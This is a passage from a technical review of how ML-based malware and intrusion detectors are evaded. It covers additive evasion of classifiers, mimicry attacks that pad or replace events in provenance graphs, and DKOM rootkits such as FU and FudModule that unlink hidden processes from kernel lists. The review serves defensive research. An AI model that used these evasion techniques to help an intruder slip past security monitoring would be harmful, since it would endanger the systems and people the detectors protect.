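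The test was also small. Jurečková and colleagues used 250 malicious and 250 benign samples per family for training, tuning and testing combined. The percentages suggest test sets of about 50 malicious files, since 1.89% is one file in 53. An attack that works on 5% of files would fail on all 50 files in such a test about one time in thirteen.

Accuracy on unaltered files did not fall for any family, and for Strab it rose from 90% to 98%. This is encouraging, but separating a single family from benign software is much easier than what a deployed detector has to do. Each test also had perhaps 50 benign files, too few to measure the false positive rates that matter in practice. A classifier that wrongly flags 1% of benign files would probably raise no false alarm on 50 of them.

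The starting figures of 77% to 96% probably exaggerate the danger to current products. Jurečková and colleagues chose these families because the tool had worked well on them, and they cite an earlier experiment in which the best combination of tools evaded leading antivirus products only 15.9% of the time. *Building an Adversarial Malware Dataset by Family and Type* reports that the 2018 EMBER classifier is much easier to evade than modern classifiers, which none of the tested tools could evade within reasonable limits on time and file size. It also reports that such tools sometimes produce faulty files even when they make only changes designed to be safe. Unless researchers run the modified programs, they count broken ones that pass the classifier as successful evasions.

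### Detectors that adapt to new malware

Li, Akil and Bertino (2026), in *Can Drift-Adaptive Malware Detectors Be Made Robust?*, used a broader set of malware, made up of Windows samples from nine months of 2024. Each month's samples came from 81 to 126 families, and 27% to 50% of those families had not appeared in the preceding month. Their detector, AdvDA, is updated monthly to handle this drift, using a fixed set of older samples and 500 recent labelled ones. It converts each program file to an image and classifies the image with a neural network.

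Li and colleagues attacked the detector in two ways. A white-box, feature-space attack slightly changed the pixels of the detector's input image in whatever direction most increased the classifier's error. The black-box attack, MalGuise, altered how control passes between parts of real program files, using transformations designed to preserve the program's behavior. The black-box attacker knew the type of features and could query the detector for a score. Li and colleagues then trained versions of the detector on the results of each attack.

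In the table, small pixel changes are at most 2 levels on a scale of 255 and larger ones at most 8. The three middle columns give attack success rates. The last column gives the share of unaltered malware detected, averaged over false positive rates of 0.5%, 1% and 2%.

| Attack used in training | Small pixel changes | Larger pixel changes | Altered programs | Unaltered malware detected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
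| None | 100% | 100% | 12.9% | 70.3% |
| Small pixel changes | 3.2% | 75.9% | 13.8% | 66.6% |
| Altered programs, recent samples only | 100% | 100% | 5.1% | 70.0% |
| Altered programs, old and recent samples | 100% | 100% | 3.2% | 31.3% |

Adversarial training with the pixel attack helped against that attack but hardly at all against the other one. The pixel attack regained most of its success when it was allowed to make larger changes. Training on these larger changes reduced its success rate to 12.1%, but detection of unaltered malware fell to 57.5%.

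An attacker who needs a working program may be unable to produce the pixel changes, so 100% is an upper limit on what that attack could do in practice. The more worrying result for a defender is that training only against pixel attacks, the standard test for defences of this type of model, would have given no measurable protection against altered programs.

The 12.9% for the undefended detector also reflects this detector more than MalGuise. Li and colleagues' attacks with the same tool on a different classifier succeeded more than 90% of the time. They suggest that the image network smooths over small, local changes to a file. Caution is also warranted because they attacked only malware that all nine versions of the detector had recognised. This made the comparison fair, but it limited each test to between 54 and 541 of the files that were easiest to detect.

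Adding altered versions of the older malware to the training data reduced MalGuise's success by less than two percentage points. The detector also lost more than half of its ability to find unaltered malware, and each update took 77 times as long as for the original detector. Training on recent samples alone was clearly better, with updates taking about three times as long as the original detector's.

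### Monotone classifiers

Adversarial training depends on examples of attacks. A monotone classifier is instead designed so that its score never falls when a feature value rises, which rules out attacks that only raise feature values. Formally, if every value in x is less than or equal to the corresponding value in x′, then the score of x is less than or equal to the score of x′. Without its negative weight, the toy detector's score is 3a. The malicious program with a = 2 then scores 6 however many harmless items the attacker adds, but any harmless program with two suspicious operations also scores 6.

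The guarantee also requires a condition on the features. *Certifiably robust malware detectors by design* (Gimenez, Sivaprasad and Fritz, 2025) proves that no number of permitted changes can reverse a monotone classifier's malicious verdict if none of them can lower a feature value. It also proves that any robust detector can be rewritten as a monotone classifier applied to processed features. This second theorem is of limited use, because the processing could simply compute the detector's own score.

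Many common features fail the condition. EMBER includes the proportion of a file made up of each byte value, and adding other bytes lowers that proportion without removing anything. Gimenez and colleagues ran eight automated attacks, each for up to a minute, on 200 malware samples. The attacks had access only to the detector's output and made changes designed to preserve the malware's function. With EMBER features, a monotone neural network resisted all eight attacks for 71.5% of samples, compared with 82.0% for an ordinary network. A monotone classifier on unsuitable features may therefore be less accurate and easier to evade.

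*Non-Negative Networks Against Adversarial Attacks* (2018) describes a related problem in an early design. The evasion rate should have been zero in theory, but some files still evaded detection. The network scored the filler at the end of a file as slightly malicious, so appending content that replaced some of the filler also removed evidence against the file.

When the features are suitable, the main drawback of a monotone classifier is lower accuracy. Benign programs often contain things that malware lacks, but the classifier cannot use them to lower a program's score. The usual example is Incer and colleagues' 2018 malware classifier. *On Training Robust PDF Malware Classifiers* (2019) reports that the monotonicity constraint reduced that classifier's detection rate over time by 13%, and proposes a narrower property for PDF files that protects only the verdicts on malicious files.

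Gimenez and colleagues found a larger loss of accuracy with 40 features that they had chosen by hand to satisfy the condition. They measured accuracy by the area under the ROC curve, where 50% is guessing and 100% is perfect. For classifiers built from a sequence of decision trees, the monotone constraint reduced it by 16 points, from 92.3% to 76.2%. The constrained version resisted every attack, but the unconstrained one already resisted 99% on the same features, so the constraint added only one percentage point of robustness against these attacks. Its main advantage is that it also protects against additive attacks that nobody has tried yet, which a one-minute test cannot measure.

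Adversarial training gave higher accuracy in the same study. A random forest with EMBER features, trained on about a thousand evasive samples, reached 97.6% accuracy, and roughly 95% of attacks on the adversarially trained models failed. Adversarial training does not guarantee protection against a new kind of change.

Herzog, McFadden and Cavallaro (2026), in *More Is Never Less*, try to avoid the trade-off. They point out that many detectors effectively add up contributions from all the features in an app, so benign features can cancel malicious ones. Their detector, MalSets, converts each feature to a list of numbers and keeps only the largest value in each position across the app. Adding a feature therefore cannot lower any of these maxima. The final score is a weighted sum of the maxima with no negative weights, so adding a feature cannot lower the score either.

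In MalSets, benign evidence still cannot lower an app's score. MalSets partly makes up for this by using more of each app's features. Conventional Android detectors use a fixed list of features chosen during training, and in Herzog and colleagues' data that list covered a median of only 27% of an app's features in the test period. MalSets uses a general text model that can process any feature name, including names that first appear after training.

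Herzog and colleagues compared the detector with twelve existing ones on apps from Google Play over 30 months. It matched the best of them on unaltered apps and had the highest F1 under attack. None of five attacks evaded it, including a white-box attack that they had adapted to its design and that could add up to 100 pieces of benign code per app. All five attacks could only make additions, so the result confirms that the detector behaves as proved. The proof does not cover an attacker who removes or obfuscates features, and Herzog and colleagues acknowledge that both are feasible.

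## Intrusion detectors that learn from records of system events

A malware classifier examines one program at a time, but an intrusion can involve many programs over days or weeks, and each step may look ordinary alone. Detectors that check short runs of system calls are poorly suited to connecting these steps, and Wagner and Soto showed that an attacker could pad a harmful sequence until it looked normal. Much of the later research therefore uses provenance graphs, which record how events are connected. A whole history should be harder for an attacker to imitate than a few consecutive calls.

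### From event records to features

The kernel handles every system call, so it can log them. Each log entry contains the process that made the call, the file, process or network connection it acted on, the type of event and the time. To build a provenance graph, software turns each process, file and connection into a node and each logged event into an edge between two nodes. If one process writes a file and another runs it a week later, both events involve the same file node, so the graph links them.

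*Sometimes, You Aren't What You Do* (Goyal, Han and colleagues, 2023) gives an example from an exercise organised by DARPA, the US military's research agency. A flaw in the Firefox browser let a malicious advertising server place code in the browser's memory. The code started a process with full privileges, and that process connected to the attacker's server. In the graph, a path runs from the advertising server through Firefox and the new process to the attacker. Processes started by Firefox normally contact websites and read network settings, so one that runs a newly written file stands out.

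A learned detector needs numbers, so the feature extraction method φ first cuts the graph G into pieces and then encodes them:

x = φ(G) = encode(pieces(G))

The detector raises an alarm if x is too far from every example of normal activity. StreamSpot, an early system, encodes small pieces of the graph around every node, adds the results and classifies the graph as a whole. Unicorn counts how often each kind of neighbourhood occurs, up to three steps from each node, and tracks how these frequencies change over time. ProvDetector examines paths of up to ten events, keeps the 20 rarest, and raises an alarm if at least three are unlike the paths it learned in training.

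Other detectors give a verdict on each node. Many use a graph neural network, which repeatedly updates each node's numbers from those of its neighbours. Sang, Zhou and colleagues (2025), in *MirGuard*, write one round of this as

h′(v) = σ( W · AGG{ h(u) : u is a neighbour of v } + b )

Here h(u) is the current list of numbers for node u. Initially, it encodes basic facts such as whether u is a file or a process. AGG combines the neighbours' lists, for example by averaging them. Training sets the values of W and b, and σ is a fixed non-linear function. After two rounds, a node's numbers depend on everything within two steps of it.

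### How normal activity dilutes a summary

Each of these methods compresses a large amount of activity into a short summary, and an intruder who controls a process can add to that activity. Suppose a detector averages the encodings of all the pieces. An attack produces m pieces whose average is at distance d from normal. If the attacker adds k pieces that match normal activity exactly, the distance becomes

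d · m / (m + k)

With m = 10 harmful pieces, d = 1 and an alarm threshold of 0.2, adding 40 normal pieces lowers the distance to 0.2, which still raises an alarm. Adding 41 avoids the alarm, because the harmful pieces, though still in the graph, now make up less than a fifth of the pieces the detector averages. The same dilution can occur around a single node if a graph neural network averages over its neighbours, though the learned weights make the effect harder to predict.

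StreamSpot adds the encodings instead of averaging them, but it keeps only the sign of each total, and enough normal pieces can change a sign. ProvDetector examines only 20 paths, which it selects for rarity, but some harmless paths are also rare, and copies of these can displace the attack's paths.

The full graph records that an intruder's process started the added activity, which could make the activity look suspicious, but the detectors lose that connection when they cut the graph into pieces. Activity further from the break-in than the detector's range gets the same encoding as if a legitimate program had caused it.

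### The 2023 mimicry attack

Goyal and colleagues tested this weakness on five detectors that classify whole graphs. Their attacker could read the system's logs to learn what was normal, and could add activity but not remove any, so the original attack stayed intact. They added normal-looking events until the detector classified the graph as normal.

They used two datasets. The StreamSpot data contains 100 recordings of one attack, in which a victim clicks a malicious link, and 500 recordings of harmless activities such as watching videos. The DARPA data comes from the exercise with the Firefox attack and mixes one successful intrusion with ordinary use of the computer. The attack evaded all five detectors every time. The table gives the approximate number of added events for the three detectors they tested on both datasets.

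| Detector | Basis of the verdict | StreamSpot data | DARPA data |
|---|---|---|---|
| StreamSpot | Sum over all pieces | 250,000–300,000 | 80,000 |
| Unicorn | Frequencies of neighbourhoods | 40,000 | 80,000 |
| ProvDetector | The 20 rarest paths | 9,000 | 10,000 |

These numbers are large, but a busy computer produces many events. In the StreamSpot data, a harmless recording averaged about 295,000 events and an attack only 28,000, so the additions brought the attack up to a normal size. In the DARPA data, 80,000 events were about 1.6% of an average benign graph. StreamSpot's figure was also high because the first attempt was crude. When Goyal and colleagues matched the frequencies of normal activity, as they had for Unicorn, 40,000 events were enough.

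The 100% success rate covers only two attack scenarios, one of them repeated 100 times. Goyal and colleagues had to rebuild two of the detectors, ProvDetector and Pagoda, and they wrote the fifth as a stand-in for a proprietary system. The result is strong evidence that the detectors share a design flaw, but it gives little idea of how often real intruders would succeed.

The attack worked without knowledge of a detector's exact settings. Goyal and colleagues changed one important setting in each of three detectors and reused the same evasive graphs. The success rate stayed at 100% in all but one case, where it fell to 86%, although some of the altered detectors already missed many unmodified attacks. Using several detectors together did not help either. An attack prepared for one type of summary usually failed against another, but a combined attack evaded StreamSpot, Unicorn and ProvDetector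 at once.

Most of these tests used edited recordings of graphs. On a real machine, side effects could have made the attack fail, so Goyal and colleagues carried out an intrusion on a test system, adding visits to legitimate websites. An attacker who knew which sites the victim visited evaded all three detectors. An attacker who knew only that the victim used Firefox also raised no alarm, though ProvDetector ranked some of the attacker's harmless visits among the 20 most unusual paths.

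Much of this success seems to come from knowing how the detectors build their features. A general-purpose attack program that learns by trial and error never evaded StreamSpot, even after seven days of training. The attack based on StreamSpot's design took less than two seconds to generate an evasive graph.

### Replacing the conspicuous events

Mukherjee, Wiedemeier and colleagues (2023), in *Evading Provenance-Based ML Detectors with Adversarial System Actions*, changed the attack itself as well as its surroundings. Their system, ProvNinja, measures how ordinary an event is by comparing it with other events of the same type from the same source:

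R(u, v, r) = number of events of type r from u to v / number of events of type r from u to anything

If a mail program has started other programs 1,000 times and two of those were a particular tool, starting that tool has R = 0.002. ProvNinja finds the events with the lowest values in an attack and looks for longer sequences of common events that lead to the same result. Against detectors that examine the whole graph, it also gives each added process some of the activity typical of the program it runs.

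Mukherjee and colleagues trained the detectors on 13 months of activity from 86 computers that volunteers used for ordinary work. They tested the detectors on two staged intrusions and on 1,206 graphs of fileless malware, which works largely through legitimate system programs. Two detectors that examined paths found 91% of the unmodified attacks on average, and two graph neural networks found 90%. ProvNinja reduced these rates to 34% and 44%, respectively. Random replacements barely lowered the rates.

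The attacker did not need the victim's records to learn what was common, because ProvNinja took its frequencies from DARPA's public data. The table shows how detection varied with the attacker's knowledge, averaged over the four detectors and a fifth, ShadeWatcher.

| What the attacker had | Attacks detected |
|---|---|
| Full access to the detector and its data | 34% |
| The detector's verdicts and public data | 41% |
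| Public data only | 71% |
| Public data only, with random replacements | 94% |

Keeping the detector's internal workings secret therefore gained the defender only about seven percentage points, while denying the attacker a copy to test against gained another 30. Mukherjee and colleagues consider it reasonable to assume that the attacker has such a copy, because many commercial products install a trained model on the user's device.

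These rates come from changes made in the feature space. For the two staged intrusions, ProvNinja proposed 211 variants, and only 22 passed rules meant to exclude those that would fail or draw attention. Some of the rejected variants needed programs that the victim might not have, and others would have disturbed the user or contacted outside servers. Security experts then had to implement the remaining variants by hand. The average rates probably overstate how easily an attacker could evade these detectors, but an intruder needs only one working variant.

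Goyal and colleagues had suggested that detectors that classify single nodes or edges might resist their attack, because adding normal activity elsewhere would not easily change how the harmful part is classified. ShadeWatcher already classified individual edges, and the ProvNinja attack cut its detection rate from 94% to 42%. Classifying smaller parts helps when the attacker adds normal activity, but less so when the attacker replaces the conspicuous events. Nasr, Rastogi and Tabiban nevertheless argue that both 2023 attack papers largely overlooked the more advanced node-level detectors, which also use the meaning of names and the order of events.

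### Detectors built to resist mimicry

MirGuard, the detector that Sang and colleagues built, is one of these node-level systems on the DARPA data. Sang and colleagues considered ordinary adversarial training impractical because there are so few recorded intrusions to train on. They instead made altered copies of normal graphs by adding and removing nodes and edges and swapping features between nodes of the same type. The changes had to be possible on a real system, so a file could not connect directly to the network. MirGuard then learns to give two copies of the same graph similar encodings by minimising

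L = −log [ exp(s(i, j)/τ) / Σₖ exp(s(i, k)/τ) ]

Here i and j are altered copies of one graph, k runs over the copies in the comparison, and s measures similarity. The constant τ controls how heavily the closest matches count. The loss is small when i resembles j much more than it resembles copies of other graphs, so the detector learns to ignore the kinds of change that make i and j differ.

Sang and colleagues tested MirGuard against five simulated manipulations, three during detection and two that corrupted the training data. Each altered 10%, 20% or 50% of the nodes or edges. In the harshest test of added connections between malicious and benign nodes, MirGuard's F1 fell from 0.989 to 0.887. The F1 scores of three earlier detectors, ThreaTrace, MAGIC and FLASH, fell from 0.949–0.972 to 0.489–0.657.

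The improvement is large, but the test manipulations closely resembled the alterations MirGuard had trained on. They also changed a fixed share of the graph, whereas Goyal and colleagues kept making changes until the detector failed. The study included no attack designed against MirGuard itself. This matters because, in the REPLICANT experiments on Android malware, hardening gave little protection against additions that the defender had left out of training.

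*ProvAgent* (Yan, An and colleagues, 2026) describes a detector that learns what is normal for each identity, such as a process with a particular name or a connection to a particular port. For each identity, the detector computes the centre of the encodings of normal behaviour and a radius that encloses 98% of them. It raises an alarm if a node's encoding falls outside the radius for its own identity or lies closer to the centre of another. A web server that starts searching through files like a search tool would set off an alarm, even though web serving and file searching are both common on the system. The system then uses language models to investigate the alarms.

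ProvAgent's rule exploits a weakness in the 2023 attack, which added normal activity whether or not it suited the program performing it. Under the rule, unsuitable additions can make a process look more suspicious. Yan and colleagues applied Goyal and colleagues' published code to DARPA data and reported stable detection in a chart, without stating the rates. They did not adapt the attack to ProvAgent. Mukherjee and colleagues' attack, which imitates the habits of particular programs, would have been a harder test.

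ProvAgent's baseline was also low. On the same dataset without mimicry, its first stage found 19 malicious nodes, missed 53 and raised 1,941 false alarms, which was still a better balance than most of its competitors achieved. MAGIC found 63 malicious nodes but raised 79,766 false alarms, even though Sang and colleagues had measured its precision at 94% on data from the same recording. Robustness figures from the two studies are not comparable because Sang and colleagues labelled 12,846 nodes as malicious, while Yan and colleagues labelled only about 70. A high score before an evasion attack may therefore reflect the labels more than the detector.

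*Beyond Nodes vs. Edges* (Yang, Xu and colleagues, 2026) presents ProvFusion, a detector that scores each node on its attributes (such as a file path or command line), its pattern of connections, and the most surprising event involving it. ProvFusion converts each score to a percentile of normal activity, applies seven tests to the scores singly and in combination, and flags the node if at least four tests are positive.

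Parts of this design should resist dilution. The attribute score ignores a node's neighbours, so extra connections do not affect it. The event score uses the maximum over a node's events instead of the average, so harmless events cannot directly cancel a surprising one. Harmless events can still change the pattern of connections and the encodings ProvFusion uses to measure how surprising an event is.

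On six DARPA datasets, ProvFusion found an average of 24.8 malicious nodes with 6.2 false alarms, compared with 7.2 and 136.5 for the next-best detector. It detected 16 of 17 attacks across these and three other datasets. One node in the attack it missed had a connection pattern more unusual than 99.4% of normal activity, but its attributes and events scored only around the 40th percentile. Requiring these scores to agree reduces false alarms but causes ProvFusion to miss some nodes that look abnormal in only one respect.

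These figures come from attacks recorded before ProvFusion existed, so they do not measure how well it would withstand an attacker who knew its design.

### True records, missing records and false ones

All the attacks described so far leave the log accurate. In their survey *SoK: Timestamps Are Not a Time Model*, Heinzl and Nissl (October 2026) distinguish this kind of mimicry, in which attackers shape their behaviour, from attacks on the evidence. They list four powers over evidence: changing the times stored with a file, deleting or delaying individual records, controlling one computer or its logging software, and controlling every source of records.

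Suppose an intruder copies a confidential file to an outside server. If the intruder uses mimicry, the log contains the file read, the transfer and perhaps 50,000 harmless events. A better detector could in principle find the two that matter. If the intruder deletes the record of the file read, the graph still shows a transfer but no longer connects it to the file. If the intruder forges that record, the graph may show a different program reading the file.

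An intruder who changes a file's stored times through ordinary system calls leaves an accurate log entry of the change, and the mismatch between the log and the stored times can reveal it. Heinzl and Nissl caution that a forged sequence of times can also be consistent, so consistency does not prove that records are genuine. If the attacker controls every source, the records alone cannot establish that an unrecorded event took place.

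Few detectors of this kind address tampering with the records. Heinzl and Nissl checked the assumptions in 38 papers on such detectors and found that 28 either assume the records are trustworthy or exclude tampering. None of the 38 states which of its conclusions would still hold if records were deleted, delayed or forged. Goyal, Sang, Yan, Yang and their colleagues all assume that the operating system and its logs are trustworthy.

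There are practical reasons for the assumption. The kernel sees every system call, so it is the obvious place to record them, and a detector that works from the log has no independent view of what happened. Researchers also treat protecting the logs as a separate problem. Sang and colleagues rely on existing systems to protect them, and Yang and colleagues assume that any later change to the logs can be detected. If a computer sends its records elsewhere immediately, an intruder who takes over the kernel cannot erase the records of what led up to the takeover.

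Such protection covers a record only after it is written. A compromised kernel can omit an event or record it falsely before the log is sealed, and the seal then protects the false version. Trusted components can also lose records without tampering, for example when events arrive faster than the logging software can store them.

The assumption is hardest to defend for the intruders these detectors are meant to catch. In the Firefox attack, the intruder's process had full privileges. Goyal and colleagues let their attacker gain higher privileges to read the logs, but assume that the attacker never alters the logs or the kernel. An intruder with such privileges may be able to install a kernel rootkit, which can change the kernel's data directly without a system call that the log would record.

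## Hiding by changing kernel data, and why detectors that watch execution miss it

Direct kernel object manipulation (DKOM) changes the records that the kernel reads when a program requests information, such as which processes are running. The kernel then returns a false result even though its functions are working correctly.

### A process that runs but does not appear

The Windows kernel keeps a list of active processes in which each entry points to the next and the previous one. Task managers and many security tools rely on this list, but the scheduler, the part of the kernel that shares out processor time, uses its own queues of threads. Threads are the sequences of instructions that the processor runs for each process. A process missing from the list can keep running because its threads are still in the scheduler's queues.

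Suppose six programs are running and an intruder removes one from the list of active processes. The task manager then shows five, but the processor still runs all six. The shortened list has no visible gap or error, so a tool that reads only this list cannot tell that a process is missing. A defender would have to compare the list with another record, such as the scheduler's.

Such records normally change only through the kernel's own functions. These functions also check the request, allocate memory and set initial values (IOActive, 2014). DKOM bypasses them, and a mistake can crash the whole system. *Kernel-level Rootkit Detection, Prevention and Behavior Profiling* (Nadim, Lee and Akopian, 2023) calls the technique extremely difficult to implement for this reason. The paper adds that attackers can use DKOM to hide drivers and active network ports as well as processes.

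### How hooking differs

A hooking rootkit hides a process by changing the results that the kernel returns, without changing the kernel's process list. The kernel keeps the addresses of its functions in tables, and the rootkit replaces one of these addresses with the address of its own function. When a tool asks for the running processes, the rootkit's function gets a copy of the true list from the original function, deletes the hidden process from that copy and returns the rest.

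This gives a defender two things to look for: the attacker's code, which has to stay in memory and run on every request, and the altered table, which should stay the same while the system is running and so can be checked against a good copy. Nadim and colleagues describe an early tool that did this check for the Linux system call table. The list of processes, however, has no fixed correct version because it changes whenever a program starts or ends, which is why Nadim and colleagues consider DKOM harder to detect than hooking.

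DKOM requires some code to change the kernel's data, so people who describe it as hiding without executing code are only partly right. After the change, the kernel's own unaltered functions produce the false answer, and the code that made the change no longer needs to stay in memory. An attacker needs to run code again only to make further changes, for example if the kernel overwrites the altered value.

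If the hidden process copies files or contacts a server, it must execute code to do so, and a detector that records system calls or network traffic may still detect it. DKOM of this kind removes the process from a list but does not disguise its behaviour.

### From the FU rootkit to current attacks

DKOM became widely known through a conference talk that was mainly about detecting hooks. In that talk, *VICE*, Butler and Hoglund (2004) presented a hook detector, then introduced DKOM with the words "No hooking required!" and demonstrated it with a rootkit called FU. *Shadow Walker*, a 2005 Black Hat slide deck, describes FU as an example of a third generation of rootkits. The first generation replaced system files on disk, and the second changed parts of the operating system in memory that normally stay fixed. FU instead removed processes from Windows' list of active processes.

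The technique works only if the attacker can already write to kernel memory. In 2004 that usually meant loading a driver, which is software that controls a device and runs with kernel privilege. *DKOM* (Butler, 2004) pointed out that Windows used only two of the processor's four privilege levels, so nothing separated the kernel from other companies' drivers.

Windows has since become stricter about which code may run in the kernel. Vojtěšek (2024), in *Lazarus and the FudModule Rootkit*, reports that these protections have forced most attackers to use data-only attacks, in which they read and write kernel memory without running their own code there. An intruder with administrator rights can still get this access, often through a flaw in a legitimate driver, and Microsoft does not promise to keep administrators out of the kernel. Defences against malicious kernel code have therefore made DKOM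 more important, because it is one of the main things an attacker can do with access to data alone.

FudModule, the rootkit that Vojtěšek analysed, works this way. It runs entirely as an ordinary program and uses a flaw to change kernel data from outside the kernel, so IOActive's statement that DKOM requires code running in kernel mode no longer holds. Microsoft (2024) reports that Diamond Sleet, a North Korean group, has used FudModule since October 2021. In August 2024 Microsoft found it in an attack by a second North Korean group, which was targeting the cryptocurrency sector through a previously unknown flaw in the Chromium browser.

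FudModule's main purpose is to disrupt the kernel's security mechanisms. The version from early 2024 used nine techniques, up from seven, and tried to suspend processes belonging to Microsoft Defender and two other security products. Vojtěšek notes that an attacker with kernel access can also stop the kernel from reporting events. A detector that learns from those events would then have an incomplete record. Most provenance-graph research assumes that this kind of tampering does not happen. According to Gen Digital, a later version also disables crash dumps, the copies of memory that Windows saves when it crashes, which makes investigation harder.

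The most recent case is less clear-cut. Kaspersky's *HoneyMyte deploys upgraded CoolClient backdoor in cyber-espionage campaign across Asia* (2026) reports intrusions in Myanmar, Mongolia, Pakistan, India and Russia in which attackers installed a signed kernel driver to hide their software. Securelist's *APT group HoneyMyte upgrades CoolClient* (2026) gives the technical analysis. The driver can remove a process from the active list, but the sample that Kaspersky's researchers analysed used only three of the driver's 33 commands, and this was not one of them. To hide, the sample relied on code that keeps running in the kernel, including a hook that removed the attackers' server addresses from network listings.

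These cases show that attackers use DKOM, but not how common it is. Nadim and colleagues note that kernel rootkits of all kinds make up a small share of malware. *Unmasking the unseen*, a 2025 conference paper, names DKOM among the techniques that still drive the development of Windows rootkits.

### Looking for rootkits in the processor's own counts

If the kernel's records may be false, a defender can look for evidence elsewhere. One possible source is hardware performance counters, which are processor registers that count events such as branches (where a program may jump to a different instruction) and cache misses (where the processor has to fetch data from slower memory). An attacker who edits the kernel's list of processes does not change these counts by doing so.

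*On the Detection of Kernel-Level Rootkits Using Hardware Performance Counters* (Singh, Evtyushkin and colleagues, 2017) tests how well a learned detector can find kernel rootkits from counter readings. It reports that in 2013 Demme and colleagues had used counters to detect over 90% of Android malware, with a false positive rate below 10%, but had reached only about 70% accuracy on rootkits.

Real rootkits usually combine several hiding methods. Singh and colleagues instead wrote five test rootkits for Windows 7 that each hid one kind of thing with one method. This let them separate the effect of the method from the effect of what the rootkit hid.

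A hooking rootkit has no process of its own to measure, because its code runs inside whatever program requests information from the kernel. Singh and colleagues therefore measured their own program, which spent about 45 seconds repeatedly running standard tools to list processes, files and network connections. These requests would trigger a hook if one was in place.

The processors could count 468 or 519 kinds of event, depending on the model, but only four at a time. Singh and colleagues dropped the events whose counts stayed at zero in initial tests. That left 244, so one complete trace took 61 runs, or about 45 minutes. Each trace consisted of the final totals, adjusted to a fixed number of clock cycles. For each rootkit, they collected 50 traces on a quiet system and 50 on a busy one, for a total of 500 infected traces. They also collected 600 traces from clean systems.

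They then ranked the counters by gain ratio, a standard measure of how much a feature reveals about a label. With Y for the label (infected or clean) and X for a counter's value sorted into ranges, it is

gain ratio = [ H(Y) − H(Y | X) ] / H(X)

H is entropy, a measure of uncertainty. The numerator is how much knowing the counter reduces uncertainty about the label. The denominator corrects for counters that seem informative only because their values fall into many ranges. A counter unrelated to infection has a gain ratio of 0, and one whose ranges match the labels exactly has a gain ratio of 1. Singh and colleagues kept only counters with what they call a confidence level of 1, which presumably means a gain ratio of 1.

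| What the test rootkit hid | Method | Significant counters |
|---|---|---|
| Network connections | Hook in a driver | 3 |
| Files | Hook in a driver | 2 |
| Processes | Hook in the system-call table | 12 |
| Files | Hook in the system-call table | 9 |
| Processes | DKOM | None |

They give the total as 16 different counters, although their list by rootkit contains only 14 different names. Either way, which counters were significant depended on the rootkit's method of hiding, not on what it hid. The two rootkits that hid files by different methods had no significant counters in common, while the two that used the system-call table shared nine. The clearest evidence is that, of the two rootkits that hid processes, one had twelve significant counters and the other had none.

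Singh and colleagues explain that the DKOM rootkit had finished altering the process list before the measurements began, so none of its code ran while the measured program was listing processes. The kernel went through the altered list with the same instructions it would have used on an unaltered one.

The result of "none" depends on a strict selection rule. If a score of 1 means perfect separation, the rule would have excluded a counter that differed slightly but consistently after DKOM, and counters that were informative only in combination. The altered list is one entry shorter, so the kernel presumably does slightly less work when reading it, but the number of processes on a real computer changes all the time, and it is hard to see how a detector could tell a hidden process from one that had ended. Singh and colleagues also tested only one DKOM rootkit, which hid processes, and measured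 its effect only after the change. Counters might register the brief burst of activity when the rootkit makes the change, if a detector happened to be measuring then.

### Why 99.91% does not apply to DKOM

In the second half of the study, Singh and colleagues tested their classifiers on real rootkits. They took 20 variants of each of five known families, Zeus, ZeroAccess, Hickit, Ramnit and Turla, and recorded 40 traces for each variant under four levels of background activity, for a total of 4,000 infected traces. They combined these with 4,000 clean traces. They had trained the classifiers on the 500 traces from their own test rootkits and 20,000 other clean traces, using only the 16 selected counters.

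| Classifier | Infected traces detected | Clean traces flagged |
|---|---|---|
| Support vector machine, linear | 99.91% | 0% |
| Support vector machine, non-linear | 99.88% | 0% |
| Decision tree | 67.43% | 0.001% |
| Naive Bayes | 51.22% | 0.52% |
| One-class support vector machine | 100% | 49.81% |

A support vector machine finds the boundary that best separates two groups of examples. The linear version missed about four infected traces out of 4,000. This is a strong result for detecting hooking, partly because none of the real rootkits had appeared in training, so the classifier could not have memorised them. However, a decision tree using the same counters missed a third of the infected traces, so the result depended heavily on the choice of classifier.

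The 4,000 traces came from only five families, so the sample is less varied than its size suggests. Zero false alarms in 4,000 clean traces is also compatible with a true false-alarm rate of up to about 0.07%. At that rate, a system that ran the test every minute would raise roughly one false alarm a day.

The 99.91% figure is almost no evidence of how well the detector handles DKOM. Singh and colleagues identified hooking in ZeroAccess, Zeus and some of the Zeus variants, and did not report that any of the 100 samples hid itself by DKOM alone. The detector could have caught a rootkit that used both DKOM and a hook, but the hook alone would have been enough to expose it. Singh and colleagues limit their conclusion to new rootkits that use attack mechanisms the detector already covers, and they state that the technique cannot detect DKOM.

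A better classifier would not help. If the counter values x have the same distribution after DKOM as on a clean system, then for any classifier f

P( f(x) = 1 | DKOM ) = P( f(x) = 1 | clean )

The detection rate equals the false positive rate at every threshold. A classifier that never flags a clean trace never flags a DKOM trace either. The one-class version, which flags about half of all clean traces, would also flag about half of the DKOM traces, which is no better than chance. This is an example of the irreducible error Smith and colleagues described.

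The training data included an unintended test of this. Of the 500 training traces labelled "infected", 100 came from the DKOM rootkit, but Singh and colleagues do not report how the finished classifiers labelled them. If these traces were indistinguishable from clean ones, a classifier with no false alarms must have classified nearly all of them as clean, despite their labels. Adversarial training would have the same problem.

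### A gap in measurement

A mimicry attack takes extra work, such as the padding in Wagner and Soto's experiment. An attacker using a DKOM rootkit doesn't need to do anything like this to the counters, or even know about counter-based detection. The counter values still come out normal because the counters measure execution and the attack changes only data.

The counters also correctly record what happens, which is an unaltered kernel reading an altered list. DKOM is in this detector's blind spot, but the same attack falsifies the records of a tool that gets its list of running processes from the kernel. The type of evasion and its remedy therefore depend on the detector as well as the attack. A detector that can be fooled by imitation may improve with better training or features that are harder to imitate, but one with a blind spot needs a new source of data.

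Singh and colleagues discussed mimicry separately, as something an attacker with a hooking rootkit might try. Whether it would work depends on why hooking changes the counters, which they did not know. They drafted explanations for individual counters but removed them because the data could not support them. The attacker probably cannot avoid the change if it comes from branches that any hook has to add, but if it comes only from running different code, the attacker might rewrite that code to have the same average effect as the kernel's own. Singh and colleagues expected the rewriting to add instructions, perhaps many, which a simpler detector such as NumChecker could notice by comparing counts during system calls with known good values.

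A hooking rootkit could also detect the measurement program and stop hiding while that program runs, but the program would then list the processes and connections that the rootkit was meant to conceal. The rootkit must therefore either run its code, which alters the counts, or stop hiding. A DKOM rootkit does not face this choice, because the list stays false whether or not the attacker's code is running.

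Singh and colleagues suspected that their method would also miss some other rootkits, including those that work by combining fragments of existing kernel code. They were somewhat reassured that most rootkits used hooks, and they thought rootkits without hooks were unlikely to provide the functions modern attacks require. FudModule weakens that argument because it changes only data and has been disrupting security products in real attacks for years. CoolClient supports the argument to some extent, since its driver includes DKOM but relies on code that keeps running for most of its functions.

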